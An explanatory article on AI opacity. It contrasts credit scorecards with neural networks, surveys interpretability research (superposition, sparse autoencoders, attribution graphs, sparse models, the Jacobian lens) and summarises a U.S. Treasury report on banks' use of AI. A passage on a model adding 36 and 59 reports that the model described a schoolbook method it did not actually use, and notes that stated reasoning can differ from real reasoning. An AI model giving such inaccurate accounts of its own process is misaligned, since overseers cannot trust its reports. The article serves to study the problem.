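# The black-box problem in AI decision-making: why training checks, testing and audits need transparency

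## What it means to call an AI model a black box

An AI system is a black box when people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. Deep learning, the family of methods behind most current AI, can produce systems so complex that even their developers cannot fully explain how the systems reach decisions. The CFA Institute calls this the "black-box problem" in *Explainable AI in Finance* (2025). The problem matters most when the output decides something about a person. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn et al., 2021) mentions medical diagnoses, loan applications and jail sentences, and notes that laws such as the U.S. Fair Credit Reporting Act and the European Union's data protection regulation require information about the reasoning behind such decisions.

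### Models, weights and training

A glossary from Harvard's Belfer Center defines an AI model as a "mathematical system trained on data" that can produce outputs from new inputs. The training separates it from a conventional program. A programmer at a bank might write a line of code that refuses every applicant with an income below $30,000. If an applicant asks why she was refused, the programmer can find that line and probably find out who asked for it.

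Nobody writes such lines for a neural network, the type of model that underlies today's language models. A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a number called a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The result, called the unit's activation, goes to the next layer. After training, the weights stay the same, while the activations are computed anew for each input.

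Training sets the network's weights, which usually start out random. The training software runs an example through the network and measures how far the output is from the right answer. Backpropagation then works backwards from that error, layer by layer, to calculate how to change each weight so that the error shrinks a little. The software makes these changes and repeats the process over an enormous number of examples.

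A large language model is a neural network that takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. In the first and longest stage of training, the right answer is the token that came next in an existing text. Developers then train the model further on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers. To produce a reply, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The largest models can have trillions of weights. Their developers wrote the training software, selected the data and fixed the number of layers, but they did not write the weights, and searching the weights will not turn up anything like the bank programmer's line about income.

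### A scorecard and a neural network

A credit scorecard gives an applicant points for each item of data, and the lender approves the loan if the total exceeds a threshold. Elder Research, an analytics consultancy, illustrates the method with age, income and home ownership. The example below uses the same three variables, with made-up points and a threshold of 100.

| Input variable | Value | Points |
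|---|---|---|
| Age | up to 25 | 20 |
| | 26 to 40 | 35 |
| | over 40 | 45 |
| Income | under $30,000 | 20 |
| | $30,000 to $50,000 | 40 |
| | over $50,000 | 55 |
| Home | rents | 15 |
| | owns | 40 |

An applicant aged 31 who earns $42,000 and rents her home gets 35 + 40 + 15 = 90 points, and the lender refuses her because the total has to exceed 100. Anyone with the table can tell her why, and what would have changed the decision. She would have got the loan if she had owned her home, which would have brought her to 115 points, or if she had earned more than $50,000, which would have brought her to 105. Being older would not have helped, because the top age band would have brought her only to 100. The table also shows that any applicant who rents gets 25 points fewer than if they owned their home.

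A scorecard comes out of data just as a neural network does. MathWorks' *About Credit Scorecards*, the manual for a piece of statistical software, describes the usual steps. An analyst picks candidate variables, sorts past borrowers into bands and measures how well each band separates good borrowers from bad ones. The usual measure is the weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = ln (share of all good borrowers in the band ÷ share of all bad borrowers in the band)

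If 60% of good borrowers and 30% of bad ones own their homes, owning has a weight of evidence of ln 2, or about 0.69. Renting, with 40% of the good and 70% of the bad, has about −0.56. The analyst then fits a logistic regression, a standard statistical model, which in this case has the form

ln (odds of repayment) = b₀ + b₁ × (age) + b₂ × (income) + b₃ × (home)

where each bracket holds the weight of evidence for the applicant's band and the b's are numbers estimated from past loans. The points are the terms of this equation, rescaled to convenient whole numbers. Each variable has a term of its own and the terms simply add up, which is why a clerk can work out the score by hand and read off what each variable contributed.

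Suppose the lender replaces the scorecard with a small neural network that takes the same three variables, passes them through two layers of 64 units and ends in a single output. It has 3 × 64 + 64 × 64 + 64 × 1 = 4,352 weights, leaving aside a constant that each unit also adds. For the same applicant it puts out a repayment probability of, say, 0.61. The lender requires 0.65, so it refuses her. A patient person with the list of weights could do the calculation on paper and get the same 0.61. The scorecard showed at a glance how much renting counted against her, but no number in the network does. The entry for renting goes through 64 different weights into the first layer, where every unit combines it with age and income, and the second layer then combines the results. Renting may greatly lower the probability for a young applicant and have no effect on it for an older one.

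An analyst can still change "rents" to "owns", run the network again and compare the scores. With three variables, she could tabulate the result for every plausible applicant, and a network this small would then hardly be a black box. Such a table soon becomes impractical as variables are added. Thirty yes-or-no items allow about a billion different applicants, a hundred allow more than 10³⁰, and a language model accepts any text.

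Unfairness can be harder to detect in a network with many inputs than in a scorecard. The CFA Institute gives the example of zip codes, which can act as a stand-in for ethnicity. A reviewer can see whether a scorecard awards points for zip code, and how many. In a network, several inputs that look harmless individually may combine into the same stand-in. The U.S. Department of the Treasury, in *Managing Artificial Intelligence Specific Cybersecurity Risks In The Financial Services Sector* (2024), passed on a similar warning from its partner agencies that hard-to-observe interactions among data points may produce problematic outcomes, and that the model's complexity may hide the source of an unfair outcome.

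### Three sources of opacity

Opacity means being hard to see into. In her 2016 paper *How the machine "thinks"*, Jenna Burrell identified three sources of opacity: secrecy, lack of expertise, and the nature of the computation itself. The distinction is useful mainly because each source has a different remedy.

The simplest reason a model can be a black box is secrecy. A lender may keep its scorecard to itself as a trade secret, or because applicants who knew how points were awarded might adjust their answers. A bank faces the same obstacle as customers when it buys a model from a vendor that supplies little documentation of its design. The U.S. Department of the Treasury says that records of testing and validation are especially valuable in that situation, and that the bank can compensate by monitoring the model frequently itself. The remedy for secrecy is disclosure, which need not be public,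 since an owner can show a model to a regulator or an auditor in confidence. ISO/IEC (2025), the international standards bodies, caution in a technical specification on explainability that inappropriate disclosure can violate security, privacy or confidentiality requirements.

A model can be opaque to someone simply because they lack the expertise to understand it. A statistician can read the logistic regression above, but most loan applicants and many of the officials who supervise lenders cannot. When the U.S. Department of the Treasury announced its report in March 2024, it listed a shortage of AI skills among its concerns and noted a gap in technical competence within the teams that manage AI risks. *Managing explanations* (2025), a paper in a series from the Bank for International Settlements, calls for regulators to invest in the skills of their own staff. Training, hiring and plainer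 documentation help with this problem, but publishing more technical detail does not help readers who cannot use what is already published.

Publishing a network's weights does not make its computation understandable, even to experts. If the lender published all 4,352 weights and the engineer who built the network went through them with the applicant, the applicant would still not learn how much renting had counted. The engineer knows things that an outsider may not, such as which data the network was trained on, but she can learn no more from the weights than any other expert can. Superposition makes large networks harder still to understand. It occurs when a network represents more properties than it has units, so that a single unit may respond to several unrelated things.

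The remaining options are to use a simpler model where one will do the job, look for ways to understand the complex one, or judge it by its behaviour. A simpler model may be less accurate. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of a risk framework from the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists the trade-off between predictive accuracy and interpretability among the difficult choices an organisation can face.

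The phrase "black box" is ambiguous, and ISO/IEC give it two separate definitions. A "closed box" gives users only its outputs. An "opaque box" lacks intrinsic interpretability, no matter who examines it. A lender's secret scorecard is closed but not opaque, because publishing it would show how it works. A language model is still opaque even if anyone can download its weights. Many commercial models are both closed and opaque, and customers can query them but cannot inspect their weights or activations. Researchers call this black-box access, and they call the ability to inspect weights and activations white-box access. Disclosing an opaque model's weights lets researchers start trying to explain it, but does not provide an explanation.

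### Transparency, explainability and interpretability

Three terms recur in discussions of the problem. Transparency means access to the facts that a given person needs about a system, which may concern its data, training, tests, internals or records of use. A lender can be transparent about most of these even when nobody understands the neural network it uses. Explainability, as the U.S. Treasury uses the term, is a system's ability to consistently give the rationale for its output. Interpretability is how well people can understand the computation inside a model, and is also the name of the research that tries to improve that understanding.

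Explainability and interpretability differ when, for example, a language model refuses to help someone get around a password. According to *Building a Vocabulary for AI Assurance*, from the newsletter projectvail, explainability covers the stated reason that such requests fall under a safety restriction. Interpretability concerns what happened inside the model to produce the refusal. The same gap exists in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. A user can follow the steps, but as projectvail notes, they do not explain why the model produced them.

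An explanation can also be clear but wrong. Phillips and colleagues require an explainable system to give reasons that its intended audience understands, but they note that a system could do this with reasons that do not reflect how it reached its output. They therefore add a separate principle of explanation accuracy, which they distinguish from decision accuracy. For example, a lender's system might rightly refuse a risky applicant but give a false reason. A faithful explanation is one that names what actually caused the output. A scorecard can easily provide one because its explanation and its calculation are the same. Neural networks usually require a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method or the model itself produces after the output, and someone then has to establish whether it is faithful.

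Official documents do not use transparency, explainability and interpretability consistently. In a draft taxonomy of AI risk, NIST (2021) used explainability for whether people can easily understand a model's operations, interpretability for whether they can use its output to make a meaningful decision, and transparency for whether the output is sufficient to evaluate compliance. Two years later, NIST wrote that transparency can answer "what happened" in the system, explainability "how" it made a decision, and interpretability "why" it made the decision and what the decision means to the user. ISO/IEC complain of "terminological inconsistency" in the field and use explainability as an umbrella term for the methods.

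The most confusing term is probably "interpretability". Researchers who study neural networks use it for a model's internal computation, which NIST's framework places under explainability. A bank that promises its supervisor an interpretable model might therefore mean that it will describe why the model made a particular prediction, which NIST accepts as a way to address many risks to interpretability. Or it might be making the far larger promise that its staff understand how the model works.

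In February 2026 the U.S. Department of the Treasury published an AI Lexicon for the financial sector, saying that inconsistent terminology and uneven risk management had made governance and oversight harder. The lexicon creates no new legal obligations, but the law firm ZwillGen expects examiners and internal auditors to refer to it (*U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services*, 2026).

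### What people need to find out

In 2024, the U.S. Department of the Treasury called for more research on explaining black-box systems, and mentioned training data, testing and auditing in the same sentence. Opacity gets in the way of checking training, testing and auditing at different points. Someone checking training needs to know what data and procedure produced the weights, and whether they left the model with tendencies its developers did not intend. A tester needs to know how the model behaves across the situations it will meet in use, including ones no tester thought to try. An auditor independent of the builders needs to be able to confirm, against stated criteria, what a company claims about its model and how it runs it.

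## Why the internal reasoning of large models is hard to read

Large language models are much harder to read than a small credit network, only partly because of their size. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out how a trained network gets from its input to its output, have a fairly detailed theory of why the steps in between are hard to find. Since 2025 they have traced some of those steps in commercial models.

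### Training selects for performance

Training reduces a model's error, which does not depend on whether a person could follow the calculation. If two sets of weights produce the same outputs, they have the same error, so training does not select for the more readable one.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example. A language model starts by converting each token into a list of numbers. Someone with access to the weights could scramble these lists with a mathematical transformation and build the reverse transformation into the weights that come next. The model's outputs would stay exactly the same, but each number in the lists would mean something else.

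*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to living organisms. The basic principles of evolution are simple, but the organisms it produces are intricate. Similarly, people design a simple training algorithm, but the mechanisms it produces appear to be very complex. The paper comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

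A network would be much easier to read if each of its units, often called neurons, stood for one thing that a person could name. Elhage and colleagues describe an ideal image classifier in which one neuron responds only to the colour red and another only to a dog's snout. Many neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, a real image-recognition network, clearly correspond to one visual property, such as a curve. Such neurons seem to be rare in large language models.

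Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A hypothetical neuron might be active for legal citations, Korean text and the word "Thursday". An analyst who saw that it was active would not know which of the three had activated it, and switching it off to remove one would disturb the other two.

Researchers therefore look for features instead of neurons. A feature is a property of the input or task that the model represents internally, such as a text being in French. It usually corresponds to a direction. A layer of 64 neurons produces 64 activations for each input, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in 64-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern across the neurons, such as a large positive activation in the first, a small positive one in the second and a negative one in the third. When several features are active at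 once, the layer's activations are the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature.

Some of the evidence for directions comes from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words. Taking the embedding for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives roughly the embedding for "queen", which suggests that gender has a direction. However, there is no settled definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three and preferred to define it as a property that would reliably have its own neuron in a sufficiently large network, though they admitted this was slightly circular. Lindsey and colleagues still called the notion "fuzzy" in 2025.

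### Superposition

A layer with 64 neurons has room for only 64 directions that are all at right angles to each other. When features lie at right angles, one can change without affecting the reading of any other. But a language model can use far more than 64 properties of text, and probably far more than even a very wide layer has neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) assumes many more features than neurons, so by the pigeonhole principle the features cannot each have a neuron to themselves. Under superposition, the features share neurons and their directions overlap.

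Three features and two neurons are enough to show how this works. The directions of features A, B and C are arrows of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other. Each arrow's two coordinates are the amounts its feature adds to the two neurons.

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Researchers can measure how strongly a feature is present by multiplying each neuron's activation by the feature's coordinate for that neuron and adding the products. For two arrows of length 1, this sum is the cosine of the angle between them, so arrows 120 degrees apart give −0.5.

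| Active features | Activations | Readout for A | Readout for B | Readout for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only A is active, the readouts for B and C should be 0 but are −0.5, an error researchers call interference. A function that replaces negative values with zero removes the error here, leaving the correct readouts of 1, 0 and 0. When A and B are both active, the same function leaves 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so A and B are each read at half their strength. When all three are active, the arrows cancel out, and the layer looks the same as when none are active.

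The example also shows where polysemantic neurons come from. Neuron 1 lies along A's direction, so an analyst might label it the A neuron. But the neurons in this example can take negative values, and B and C each move neuron 1 to −0.5, so it responds to all three features. A value of 0.5 could mean that A is present at half strength, or that A is present at full strength together with B or C.

The arrangement works well as long as the features rarely occur together. If each is independently active on 1% of inputs, two or more are active together on only about 3 inputs in 10,000, compared with half of all inputs if each is active half the time. Many properties of text are rare, since most tokens have nothing to do with any particular person or subject.

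Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn such arrangements by themselves. They trained networks to squeeze a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recover it, using the formula

recovered features = ReLU (WᵀWx + b)

where x is the list of features, the columns of W are their directions, b is a constant for each feature and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. In one experiment, the network had two dimensions for five features of differing importance. When the features were nearly always present, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it stored all five in the shape of a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU step never stored more features than they had dimensions.

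In a pentagon, neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart, so their interference is positive and ReLU alone does not remove it. The network can learn a negative constant that pushes small readouts below zero, where ReLU removes them. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, this also shrinks the genuine values.

Large layers can pack in many more features because the number of directions almost at right angles to each other can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. A layer with thousands of neurons could in principle hold an enormous number of features with little interference between any two. But according to the same review, a single linear map, the simplest way to read the features back, can recover every combination of active features only if the layer's width grows almost with the square of the number active at once.

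Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear which of their results would carry over to real networks. Superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models, though a widely used one. It may also be too simple. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* cites recent work in which some features have a more complicated shape than a single direction.

### Sparse autoencoders

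If a layer has packed its features into too few dimensions, researchers can try to unpack them into more. The standard tool is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that they train on the activations of the model they want to read. It takes the activations of one layer, computes a much longer list of numbers from them, and then tries to rebuild the original activations from the list. Its training minimises the sum of two quantities:

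error in rebuilding the activations + λ × penalty for the numbers that are not zero

The penalty makes the list sparse, so only a few of its entries are active for any one input. For the layer with two neurons, an ideal sparse autoencoder would have three entries, one for each arrow, and only the first would be active when A was present alone. The researchers do not know the arrows in advance, so the autoencoder has to find them from many examples. It can do so only because the features rarely occur together.

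A researcher then looks at the texts on which an entry is most active and gives the entry a label. If the texts all mention the Golden Gate Bridge, the label is easy to choose. Language models can also suggest labels, but Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues generally found human labels more reliable in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Researchers also use these autoencoders to estimate how much superposition there is in a trained network, as in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025).

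The features found depend partly on the researchers' choices, including the value of λ and the length of the list. A longer list often splits a general feature into narrow ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, completed with the word "during". Using a method related to the sparse autoencoder, they looked for a feature that was active on all twelve and found none. Narrow features can also leave gaps in general ones, so a feature might cover U.S. cities except New York and Los Angeles. An analyst who searched for a single feature for "the applicant is a woman" could likewise miss some of the cases.

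### Attribution graphs

A list of active features does not show how one feature leads to another. In March 2025, Anthropic published a paper describing a method for tracing those connections (Ameisen et al.) and another using it to study Claude 3.5 Haiku (Lindsey et al.).

Claude, like other current language models, is a transformer, a type of network that alternates between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens, and MLP layers process the information at each token separately. The researchers trained a replacement for the MLPs called a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts an MLP's output instead of reconstructing its input. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active at each token.

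They then ran one prompt through the model and held fixed which tokens the attention layers drew on. With those fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features. Each contribution is the earlier feature's strength multiplied by the weight that connects the two. An attribution graph shows the features as nodes and the contributions as arrows. It applies only to that prompt and to one token of the answer.

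For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph showed that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". It also showed a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model apparently worked out the answer in two steps and used a shortcut at the same time. The researchers found parallel routes like these in almost every prompt they studied.

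A complete graph of a model's internal reasoning can have millions of arrows, even for a short prompt. Automatic pruning removes about nine in ten nodes and loses about a fifth of the explanation, but it can still leave hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. Researchers grouped related nodes by hand to make a diagram that a person could understand.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and they write that even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. One reason is that the replacement model doesn't fully match the original. In tests on a smaller research model, the largest replacement produced the same next token as the original on only half of a set of prompts that left out the easiest ones. To make the graph match the original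 on a given prompt, the researchers add "error nodes" for the differences, which have no interpretation. When they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malicious code in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not trace why the model had refused.

The fixed attention layers are another reason. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, and it chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature that was active on the correct option. It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step took place in the attention layers. In May 2025, Anthropic released software that produces such graphs for models with published weights. The accompanying *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) described the graphs as "(partially)" revealing a model's steps.

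### How a model adds 36 and 59

Addition is a good test of these methods because everyone knows the right answer and how people get it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, the graph showed several parallel paths. One path estimated the size of the answer, going from features for numbers near 36 and near 60 to a feature for sums near 92. Another path dealt only with the last digit, going from a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 to features for sums ending in 5. Together the paths gave 95.

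This unfamiliar method arises partly because a neuron is active only if its combined input reaches a threshold. Suppose one neuron received two numbers directly and was active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. It would also have to be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because those two sums recombine the same four inputs. A neuron therefore cannot detect "the sum is 5" in a single step, and the model needs an intermediate step with something like the entries of a memorised addition table.

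Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in school. The graph for this conversation showed the same estimates and last-digit features as before. According to the researchers, the model learned to add and to explain addition separately, with its explanations imitating those in its training data and its method of adding coming from backpropagation. Other experiments have also found that a model's stated reasoning can differ from how it reached its answer.

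The last-digit feature was also active in texts that contained no explicit addition problem. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 plus 36 is 1995. Another was a table of astronomical measurements, where the model predicted the end of an observation from its start and its usual length. An analyst who had seen the feature only in such texts might not have guessed that it was related to arithmetic.

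### Models trained with few connections

Researchers use sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs to try to untangle a network after its training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead trained networks to be less tangled. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was not zero. Each neuron then had just a few connections, which made the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

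Researchers trained the models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, each with a choice between two continuations. For each task, an algorithm removed as many parts of the model as it could without letting performance fall below a set level, leaving what is called a circuit. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, "dense" models that predicted text about equally well.

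One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, which makes it about as readable as a credit scorecard. One neuron detects that a token is a quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

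A second circuit determined whether a list in the code needed one closing bracket or two. It averaged a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens. Because that average shrinks as more tokens without brackets are added, the researchers correctly predicted that long lists would cause the model to make mistakes. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence than a plausible diagram, because the researchers found a fault by reading the circuit and then confirmed it by testing the model's behavior.

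At a fixed total size, sparser models were easier to read but predicted text less well. Larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, a tiny fraction of the number in the largest language models. They describe their models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and think these models are unlikely ever to match the leading ones. They interpreted three circuits by hand, which they had picked because they seemed simple, and each took a researcher roughly a day.

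Researchers have also tried to use a sparse model as a readable stand-in for an existing dense one by training maps that translate between the two models' activations, but the results are preliminary. For now, sparse models are much easier to interpret than dense ones. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a follow-up study, reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, which was not true of weights in dense models.

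### Concepts a model could put into words

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers published a method that works on larger commercial models without replacing any of their layers. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for concepts that a model could express in words, whether or not it does.

A small change to the activations at a middle layer passes through the remaining layers and makes some words more likely, either immediately or later in the text. The researchers measured this effect on 1,000 prompts and averaged it:

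J = average of (change in the final layer's activations ÷ small change in the middle layer's activations)

Each layer has its own J, a grid of numbers called a Jacobian. Multiplying a layer's activations by its J and then applying the model's usual last step, which turns activations into a score for each token, gives a ranked list of words. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens. The averaging is meant to separate what an activation generally makes the model more likely to say from its effect in one particular text.

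For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" at the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They tried similar swaps on 50 prompts that required an unstated intermediate step. The answer changed to the expected one in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers, but not how the model had added 4 and 17.

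Gurnee and colleagues compare these concepts to a global workspace, a term from a neuroscience theory in which the brain makes a small selection of information available to many processes at once. The comparison is about function, and they take no position on whether the models have experiences. It matters for reading a model because the selection is small. The concepts that the lens picks up never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in a layer's activations.

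Experiments with a Spanish passage show what the remaining activity can do. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the lens directions, the model said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In another experiment, the model continued a text with fixed-width lines and broke them at about the right place. It must have kept track of the width somehow, but numbers appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked for the length of a line.

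The lens may therefore show some of the steps in a model's answer to an explicit question but miss a process that affects its behaviour without passing through those concepts. It also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Exchanges worked most reliably for countries and poorly for small numbers. The researchers could not tell whether the models handle small numbers outside the workspace or represent them in a form that the lens does not match.

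### How far interpretability will reach

Researchers disagree about whether results like these will ever add up to an understanding of a large model. Ameisen and colleagues divide the work into four steps: splitting the network into parts, describing the parts, finding out how they interact, and checking the descriptions. They refer to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a January 2025 paper by Lee Sharkey and colleagues, for a fuller account.

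Describing the parts is harder than the examples suggest. In the addition study, the researchers had a complete record of each feature's activity for all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. This revealed many mistakes in the labels they had given the features after looking at ordinary texts. For instance, they had labeled the feature for adding 6 and 9 as a feature for sums that end in 5. Nobody can make a complete record for a feature related to refusing requests or judging a borrower's reliability, so similar mistakes there could go unnoticed.

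Doubts about mechanistic interpretability as a whole grew in 2025. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers reported negative results with sparse autoencoders and turned to more pragmatic methods. In May, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott called the search for mechanistic interpretability a "misguided quest" in the title of a commentary.

How readable a large model can be depends largely on whether its computation has a description short enough for people to use. Gao and colleagues mention the idea that a dense network approximates a much larger network that is sparse and untangled. If so, better tools might recover the untangled network, but people would still have to make sense of something that large. Lindsey and colleagues report that their most consistent finding was the "massive complexity" behind even simple answers. They think only an overwhelmingly large graph could describe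 the mechanisms faithfully, but they see their method as a step toward better ones that they expect will replace it.

How much of a model's reasoning someone needs to read depends on their purpose. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the symptoms of a pregnant patient and asked which other symptom a doctor should ask about. The prompt did not mention preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but features representing it were active inside the model and led it to suggest visual disturbances. A doctor could find it useful to know which diagnosis the model had represented, even without a full account of how it got there. The researchers warn that this was a simple, textbook case and does not justify relying on the model without a human expert. Ruling out that the model gave weight to the patient's ethnicity would require a much fuller account, because a partial graph of the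 model's computation might omit that influence.

At present, researchers can often name some of the concepts active in a large model and trace a few of the steps behind a short answer. They can describe a complete circuit for simple tasks in small models trained for the purpose. They cannot list everything that contributed to a single answer from a commercial model. An attribution graph covers only one token, whereas a written assessment of a loan application may contain hundreds.

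### Testing a reading by intervening on the model

A feature that is active whenever a model answers questions about Texas may be a by-product of something else and have no influence on the answers. To find out, researchers change the feature while the model is running and see whether the output changes as they would expect from their interpretation of it.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the Dallas example in this way. They fixed the feature labels and groups before measuring any effects. When they suppressed the features for Dallas, the features for Texas became weaker, those for capitals hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones in the original prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". A model that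 had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin would not be expected to give that answer.

Two further tests apply to a complete circuit. Gao and colleagues froze every part of their model outside the circuit at its average activation, and the model could still do the task, so the circuit was sufficient. When they removed the circuit and left the rest of the network intact, performance fell severely, so the circuit was also necessary.

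An intervention can succeed for the wrong reason. The direction for "spider" might contain a trace of its leg count, 8, and the direction for "ant" a trace of 6, so swapping them would insert the answer along with the animal. Gurnee and colleagues checked for this by also swapping the answers directly and comparing the layers at which each swap took effect. Swapping the intermediate concept worked earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had computed the answer.

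They also tested whether the lens had found the part of the representation that mattered. They used another method to build a direction for each intermediate concept, then split it into a part inside the workspace and a larger part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as expected in 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for the outside part. The second figure fell to 6% when they prevented the outside part from acting through the workspace.

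Interventions on attribution graphs have been less exact. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6 in the sum 36 + 59, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the feature for a number ending in 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. The researchers usually changed several features at once and reported the result for the layer where the effect was greatest, which makes it easier for an interpretation to pass the test. They also compared the effects of the same interventions on the replacement model and the original model. The effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged considerably over the following layers.

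Interventions can only test mechanisms someone has already proposed. An interpretation may pass every test and still leave out a second mechanism that produces the same answer, and researchers who find nothing suspicious may have looked in the wrong place. Lindsey and colleagues write that if their method found no problem in a model, this would be only modest evidence that the model was safe, because there would be a significant chance that they had missed one.

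## What the U.S. Treasury reported about opacity, and what bank supervisors did next

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI gave the U.S. Treasury 150 days to publish best practices for managing AI-specific cybersecurity risks at financial institutions. For the resulting report on AI in finance, published in March 2024, the Treasury held 42 interviews in late 2023 with financial firms of all sizes, trade associations, consultants, and companies that sell data, AI or anti-fraud services. The passage on black-box AI takes up less than a page and is one of ten items in the chapter on next steps.

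### Why firms kept generative AI away from sensitive uses

Most of the firms told the U.S. Department of the Treasury that they found it hard to explain advanced machine-learning models, especially generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. This is partly because the Treasury requires a system to give its rationale "on a consistent basis". A credit scorecard easily meets that standard because the same application always gets the same points for the same reasons, but a language model may give different reasons for the same refusal at different times.

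The firms mainly avoided the problem. They said they were limiting generative AI to uses where they were unlikely to have to show how it had arrived at an output. Many started with low-risk tools, such as coding assistants. They generally acknowledged that generative models were very difficult to validate for uses that demand high assurance. Validation is a bank's own expert check of whether a model works as expected and what its limits are. The Treasury expected that the need for explanations might grow as firms moved to uses that raise concerns about safety, privacy or consumer protection.

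Firms were much more comfortable with older kinds of machine learning. Many had used them to detect fraud for more than a decade, and one large firm estimated that models trained on its own records had cut fraud by half. One likely reason for the difference is that a bank usually finds out later whether a payment was fraudulent, so it can judge a fraud model by its results even if nobody can follow the calculation. It has no similar record of whether a generated summary of a loan file was accurate.

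Some of the opacity came from vendors. Interviewees told the U.S. Department of the Treasury they were frustrated that vendors' descriptions of AI products did not always match the banks' understanding of how those products worked. Some vendors had bought the AI from other vendors, which left the bank two steps away from whoever had built the model. One large firm had about 400 employees working on AI for fraud prevention, while smaller firms said they relied entirely on outside providers, so the firms with the least expertise also tended to have the least access. Interviewees wanted vendors to supply a standard description of each generative AI system's data, similar to a nutrition label.

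### The missing framework

Industry representatives said they would benefit from research into explaining black-box systems. The U.S. Department of the Treasury suggested that this research could consider the training data, the outputs, and the "before and after states" of the models. The department did not define the last phrase, which could mean comparing a model before and after training or an update. It added that solutions could include robust testing and auditing.

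The Treasury advised firms to establish best practices for using generative AI without explainability until such solutions exist. For example, firms could maintain the quality of the data used to train the models, and use the systems only when explainability is not necessary. Firms were largely doing the second already, and the advice left them to decide when an explanation was necessary.

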